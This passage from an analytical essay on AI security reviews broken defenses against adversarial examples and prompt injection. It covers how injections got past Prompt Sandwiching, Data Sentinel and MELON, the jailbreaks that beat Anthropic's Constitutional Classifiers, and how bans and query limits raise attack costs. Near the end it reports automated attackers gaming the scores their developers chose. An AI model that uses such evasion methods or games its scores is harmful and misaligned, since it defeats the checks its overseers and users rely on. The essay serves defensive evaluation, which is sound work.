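Spoiled gradients were the main cause of failure in 2018, but no single cause dominated in 2020. Tramèr and colleagues marked which of their six themes applied to each of the thirteen defenses. The most common theme, attacking the whole defense instead of part of it, applied to seven. Targeting the most important parts and choosing an easier objective each applied to six, and no other theme applied to more than five. An attacker who used only one of these ideas would have missed about half the defenses.

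The attacks were mostly familiar. Athalye and colleagues had to develop new techniques in 2018, but Tramèr and colleagues used only known ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports no completely new strategies among those its automated search found. The designers could therefore have found most of these failures themselves, but they had not looked hard enough or had looked in the wrong place.

Many of the defenses also relied on a trait of known attacks that new attacks didn't need to share. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request on the theory that an injection distracts the agent from it. The search got past this defense with an injection that presented the malicious action as a step required to complete the request. Data Sentinel looks for text that pulls a model away from its assigned task. It missed a text that told a model assigned to judge sentiment that its main task was to label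 messages as spam or normal, with sentiment as a secondary signal.

Zhan and colleagues' version of adversarial fine-tuning is an extreme case of the problem, because they trained the agent only on injections that had already failed against it. This cut the success rate of ordinary injections from 56% to 12% on one agent, but an optimized attack then succeeded more than half the time.

They also tested each defense against the attack strings written for the others. In most cases, the strings written for a defense worked best against it. This is some evidence that adapting the attack mattered, since the defenses did not all fail to one strong attack.

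Combining defenses tends to help less when they share weaknesses. Athalye and colleagues note that a combination is usually not much stronger than its strongest part, and *The Attacker Moves Second* reports that attacks still worked when several filters ran together. Zhan and colleagues thought combining detectors might help but did not test it.

### What was visible beforehand

A useful warning sign has to be visible before anyone attacks the defense. Several features that sound reassuring do not distinguish the defenses that withstood attack from those that failed.

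| Feature | Survivors that had it | Failures that had it |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance at a leading conference | Both from 2018 | All seven from 2018 and all thirteen from 2020 |
| Complete public code in 2018 | Adversarial training | Three of the seven |
| A modest claim | Adversarial training (46%), cascade version (16%) | PixelDefend (46%), random resizing (33%) |
| Training against freshly computed attacks | Adversarial training | k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training, Data Sentinel |
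| None of the 2018 warning signs | Adversarial training | None of the seven from 2018, as far as Athalye and colleagues knew |
| A proof or ordinary code that limits every attack in the threat model | Randomized smoothing, CaMeL | None in the five studies |

Publishing a defense's code makes it easier to check but no stronger. Defenses with modest claims can also fail. PixelDefend's designers claimed almost the same accuracy as Mądry and colleagues, but its accuracy fell to 9% under attack. According to *The Attacker Moves Second*, defenses that merely report near-zero attack success on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break.

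Training against freshly computed attacks helps only if those attacks are strong. Mądry and colleagues had evidence that their attack, PGD, was strong, because it reached nearly the same loss from 100,000 starting points. Data Sentinel was also trained against an adapting attacker, but nobody has an attack on text as dependable as PGD is on images. A designer who uses this method for a language model therefore needs to show that the training attack is close to the best one available.

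The last two rows of the table best separate the defenses that survived from those that failed, but very few survived, and researchers drew up the warning signs after studying the failures. Randomized smoothing and CaMeL also come from outside the five studies, so they count as survivors more because of the argument for them than because of a record of failed attacks.

Defenses commonly use a trained network or prompted language model to screen inputs for attacks, and their record is worse than the overall 86%. Three of the detectors from 2017 and five from 2025 work this way. Attackers got past all eight, which gives a forecast of 90% that they will get past the next one.

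A claim that a defense is provable should lower the estimated chance that it will be broken only if the proof covers the attacks in question. *The Attacker Moves Second* cites MELON's paper under a title that calls MELON a "provable defense", but an attacker who knew how MELON worked got past it in 95% of scenarios on one model.

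## Real attackers, secrecy and cost: where the assumption may ask too much

The researchers who broke 50 of 52 defenses were unusually skilled, and in most cases they knew how their targets worked. Most criminals know less, and many have an easier way to get what they want. Some researchers have therefore objected that robustness tests measure resistance to attacks that hardly anyone makes. Companies that run chatbots protect them partly by making attacks slow, expensive and easy to notice, and most adaptive tests don't measure these protections.

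### Changes too small to see

Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real product whose attackers would have to make changes too small to notice. They found no compelling example, although more than fifty papers on defenses had assumed such small changes.

The usual example was a stop sign altered so that a self-driving car misreads it. But anyone who wants to cause a crash can put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. The car's designers have to plan for missing signs anyway, because signs also blow over in the wind.

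Other attackers have even more freedom. A spammer can draw a new picture as long as people can read the advertisement, and a thief with a stolen phone can show its face-recognition camera anything. Limits on pixel changes don't even describe invisible changes well. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see but usually counts as a large change on the standard measures.

The reply from Carlini and colleagues, that failing under small changes almost certainly means failing under realistic attacks, is sure to hold if the realistic attacker can also make the small changes. Let $S$ be the set of small changes and $R$ the set of everything a real attacker can do. If $S\subseteq R$, then

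$$\min_{x'\in R}\mathbf{1}\{f(x')=y\}\;\le\;\min_{x'\in S}\mathbf{1}\{f(x')=y\}.$$

The condition holds for someone who uploads image files. It is doubtful for the stop sign, because a vandal cannot control each pixel that the car's camera records. It can also fail for malware, because a small change to the numbers a detector computes may not correspond to any working program. The inequality also runs in only one direction, so a car that withstands every small change may still fail when a bag covers the sign. Carlini and colleagues accept this last point and add that few people would profit from making self-driving cars crash.

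This objection challenges the threat model but not the adaptive-adversary assumption. Gilmer and colleagues' attackers can still choose their attack after seeing the defense, and they have more attacks to choose from. The objection matters most when making a model robust reduces its ordinary accuracy, as adversarial training does. A car that withstands invisible changes to signs but misreads more normal signs could be more dangerous overall. Most of the objection does not apply to language models, because their threat models never limited attackers to small changes.

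### Attackers who don't compute gradients

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argued that real attackers use simple tactics, and that security staff have therefore not made defenses against adversarial examples a priority. It also argued that threat models should include what an attack costs. It drew on case studies that included 100 phishing pages that had evaded detection and a 2021 contest in fooling phishing detectors. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify anyone who had computed gradients for a real attack.

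*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) uses this finding to argue against expensive defenses for systems that watch network traffic for break-ins. Outsiders can't see such a system's gradients, and it isn't designed to answer their queries. But an attacker may not need gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could make random changes and keep whichever works best.

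The attacks on language models in 2025 and 2026 support that reply. The evolutionary search that broke most of the twelve defenses in 2025 used no gradients, and neither did the people in the contest, so an attack can be fully adaptive without them. No criminals are known to compute gradients, but that is weak evidence that none do, because an investigator who finds a malicious file often can't tell how the attacker made it.

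The broader claim, that attackers use simple tactics, has more support. ShadowLeak required only an email with hidden text. But ShadowLeak and its successor, ZombieAgent, were demonstrations by a security company, so they show that an attack can be simple but not how often criminals use one. Attackers may also use simple tactics only because those tactics still work, and they can change tactics when that stops being true, as spammers did.

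### The software around the model

Bruce Schneier (2020), in *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, predicted that most attacks on machine learning systems would go through the ordinary software around the model. He compared these systems with encryption, which attackers usually bypass because the computers and people that use it are much easier to attack than the mathematics. Researchers had made a toy turtle that a classifier misclassified as a gun. A hacker who got into the system could instead swap the labels "turtle" and "gun", and even a perfectly robust classifier would not prevent this.

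Schneier also gave a reason to take attacks on the model seriously, which is that an attacker can send a misleading input through the system's normal interface. This is safer for the attacker than breaking into a network and may be easier to repeat against many targets.

Both routes appear in the cases from 2025 and 2026. US government testers took over ChatGPT Agent by combining ordinary software flaws with a prompt injection. OpenAI also patched a leak through the system that looks up website addresses. But the sender of a ShadowLeak email didn't have to break into anything.

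Prompt injection has therefore made the model an easier way in than Schneier expected. He also thought attacks and defenses would settle down as they had in cryptography, but the results of 2025 suggest this hasn't happened yet. These cases don't show how many real attacks use each route, so he may still be right about most of them.

### Constitutional Classifiers

The best-documented attempt to make attacks on a chatbot take more effort comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two filters meant to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One checks the user's message, and the other checks the answer as Claude writes it and can cut it off partway. A language model writes the training examples for both, following a list of permitted and forbidden subjects that Anthropic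 calls a constitution.

The filters are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly all questions in a subject. Sharma and colleagues reasoned that a person without training would need detailed and reliable answers at every step of making a weapon. They invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. The testers had ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for getting the prototype to answer all of them. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the testers spent 4,720 hours on the attacks, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

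The testers submitted 113 reports, and in none of them did the model answer all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. In nine, it answered more than six at that level. Many of the best results came from harmless-sounding rewordings or very long answers, which may have earned points from the automatic grader without giving much real help.

But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it impractical to sell. A later version added only 0.38 percentage points to refusals and 23.7% to computing costs. In the paper, human testers attacked only the prototype. Sharma and colleagues tested the later version with automatically generated jailbreaks, and it let through 4.4% of them, compared with 86% without the filters.

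In February 2025, Anthropic put a version of its constitutional classifiers covering chemical weapons online for a week. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post with the same title as the paper, reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to jailbreak it. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four participants did so in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

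Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had asked its testers to find a universal jailbreak, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal a gap. How much such a gap matters depends on the attacker. If someone needs ten detailed answers and has an independent 60% chance of getting each, the chance of getting all ten is $0.6^{10}$, or 0.6%. A trained chemist who lacks only one step has a 60% chance of getting the answer they need.

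### The newer versions

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested several successors in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). Attackers had gotten past the older filters by splitting a request into harmless-looking pieces or by having Claude disguise its answer, so the new "exchange" filter reads the question and the answer together. In the final version, a test of the outputs of Claude's inner layers, which uses very little compute, screens every conversation and sends only about 5.5% of them to a larger filter.

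In the table, "serious flaw" means an attack that got more than five of eight questions answered with at least half the detail of an unprotected model, and "universal jailbreak" means one that got all eight answered that way.

| Version | Test queries | Serious flaws | Universal jailbreaks | Added computing (older filters = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older filters | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 | 0.073 |
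| Exchange filter | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 | 0.038 |
| Two-stage filter | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050 |

The testers needed an average of 27 hours to find each universal jailbreak against the older filters and 100 hours for the one against the exchange filter. They spent about 1,736 hours on the final version, and its one serious flaw took 30 hours to find. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final version adds roughly 1% to the computation needed to run one of the company's larger models.

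The drop in cost is large and clear, but the improvement in robustness is less certain. If the final version had as many flaws per query as the two-stage filter, testers would have found one or none about 48% of the time. At the older filters' rate, they would have done so about 12% of the time. Both figures assume that flaws turn up independently, and the tests differed in their questions and prizes. Anthropic says refusals fell by 87%, comparing 0.05% with the 0.38% from early 2025. Compared with the older filters in the table, they fell by about a third.

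The count of zero for the two-stage filter didn't last either. Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that experts outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* that an automated attack had succeeded against Constitutional Classifiers. The attack took months to develop and used accounts exempt from bans.

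### Cost as a defense

Constitutional Classifiers would count as broken by the standard used for the 52 defenses. But the filters forced skilled people to spend days or months on an attack, and that is enough for some purposes.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues set a stricter standard. They gave their attackers a lot of computing power because they wanted to learn whether each defense worked, not how hard it was to break. They accept that a defense can rely on the amount of computation an attack requires, as encryption does, but say that a defense that a cluster of graphics processors can break within a day does not offer that kind of security.

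A 128-bit encryption key has $2^{128}$ possible values, so a machine that tried a trillion of them per second would need about five billion billion years on average to find the right one. Adding one bit doubles the attacker's work and adds almost none for the user. Nobody knows a similarly easy way to double the work of finding a jailbreak. An attacker with ten times as many computers can also search for jailbreaks much faster, then share the result with people who did none of the searching.

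The time and money an attack takes can still protect a system if the attacker has little to gain, or if the defender notices a successful attack and blocks it before many people use it. They offer less protection when one success could cause a disaster. A group trying to make a weapon might be willing to work for months, as the British researchers did.

Some jailbreaks also make the model's answers less accurate even when they succeed. Cunningham and colleagues tested two of them on graduate-level science questions, and Claude's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. An untrained attacker would have trouble telling which answers were wrong. The loss varied a good deal, though, and Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find methods that reduce accuracy less.

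### Secrets, query limits and bans

Keeping a defense's design secret gives some protection, but apparently not much. The evolutionary search beat MELON in most scenarios without knowing its design, and it also usually got past Google's proprietary Model Armor.

Secrecy is a reasonable addition once the defense has done well against people who knew the design. Sharma and colleagues did roughly this when they described the system's architecture to the testers but left some details out of the paper. The withheld details are not a secret in Kerckhoffs's sense, however, because Anthropic could not replace them as easily as a key.

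Query limits and bans work differently, because they raise the price of each attempt even for an attacker who knows everything. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, every failure sets off an alarm, the company closes an account after $m$ alarms, and a new account costs $a$. The attacker needs about $1/p$ attempts on average, so the accounts cost roughly

$$\frac{a}{p\,m}.$$

If one attempt in 198,000 succeeds and each $5 account is allowed ten alarms, a success costs about $99,000 in accounts. If the company allowed unlimited attempts, one $5 account would be enough.

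The calculation may not hold for every attack. An attacker may practice on another model and then need only a few queries, as when Carlini and Wagner fooled a distilled network with images made using an ordinary one. Some failed attempts may also set off no alarm. The British attack learned from each query only whether the filter had flagged it, so its developers recommend looking for patterns across many queries. They say that so many flags would probably have gotten ordinary accounts banned, which makes monitoring part of the defense, but they didn't test how well it would work.

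Banning accounts works poorly against prompt injection because the attacker puts the instruction in an email or web page, and it runs in the victim's account. Closing that account would only add to the harm, though a company could ban the accounts that attackers use for practice.

Developers can fairly count all these measures if they state them in the threat model and report how well the defense works without them. Anthropic noted that its public demonstration was easier than a real attack because an automatic grader told participants when an answer was good enough and the company didn't update the filters during the week. A real attacker would have to judge the answers unaided and might find that a jailbreak had stopped working.

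### Rare failures without an attacker

Many machine learning systems face no serious attackers, but Carlini and colleagues recommend testing them with adaptive attacks too. In their example, a system fails on one input in a billion. A million random trials would have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, and it would take about three billion to have a 95% chance. Yet a service that handled a billion inputs a day would fail about once a day. If a strong search for failures finds none, that is good evidence that one won't occur by chance.

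The argument is less useful when the search succeeds, because it then shows that a failure exists but not how often it will happen. An adversarial image may require coordinated changes to thousands of pixel values, which random camera noise is extremely unlikely to produce. KataGo plays far better than any human in ordinary games even though new attacks keep beating it. A developer with no attackers should therefore use adaptive attacks to find possible failures and then estimate how likely each one is in normal use. If the developer treats every failure as equally urgent, they could give up accuracy on common inputs to prevent errors that would never have occurred.

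### The security mindset and AI alignment

A related dispute concerns AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for borrowing from computer security in his dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017). Ordinary paranoia means thinking of possible attacks and blocking each one. The security mindset means designing a system so that its safety depends on as few assumptions as possible. For example, a programmer with ordinary paranoia guards the file of users' passwords, while one with the security mindset stores only scrambled versions, from which a thief can't easily recover strong passwords.

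The analogy with alignment doesn't require a human attacker. Yudkowsky worries about a powerful AI system that searches a great many possible actions for the one that scores best by some measure. If the measure is slightly wrong, the search will tend to favor actions that exploit the error, much as an attacker would.

Quintin Pope, a machine learning researcher, objected in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) that machine learning differs too much from security for the analogy to be a good guide. Security is hard largely because intelligent people try to make systems fail. Alignment has no such opponent, he argued, unless developers create one, and a system that shares its developers' goals has no reason to look for ways around them. Habits from other kinds of engineering can also mislead. For example, averaging the code of two programs would produce nonsense,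 but averaging the parameters of two related networks sometimes produces a better network.

Pope is right that the record of broken defenses isn't conclusive. In nearly all of those cases, someone was trying to cause the failure, so they are weak evidence of how a model behaves when nobody is. His warning about borrowed habits also fits what happened to the bug-fixing expectation.

But a search can exploit a flaw without anyone intending it to. The automated attackers in *The Attacker Moves Second* and *Claudini* sometimes did this, raising the scores their developers had chosen without getting better at the task those scores were meant to measure.

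These examples support the part of Yudkowsky's argument that concerns search. But they are small, and people noticed the cheating by checking the results. They don't show that a more capable system would turn against its developers, or that a flaw in its training would be as easy to exploit as a flaw in a filter. The case for adaptive testing is strongest where a system searches hard against a fixed measure, as these automated attackers did, and weaker where a model answers ordinary questions and nothing selects for its mistakes.
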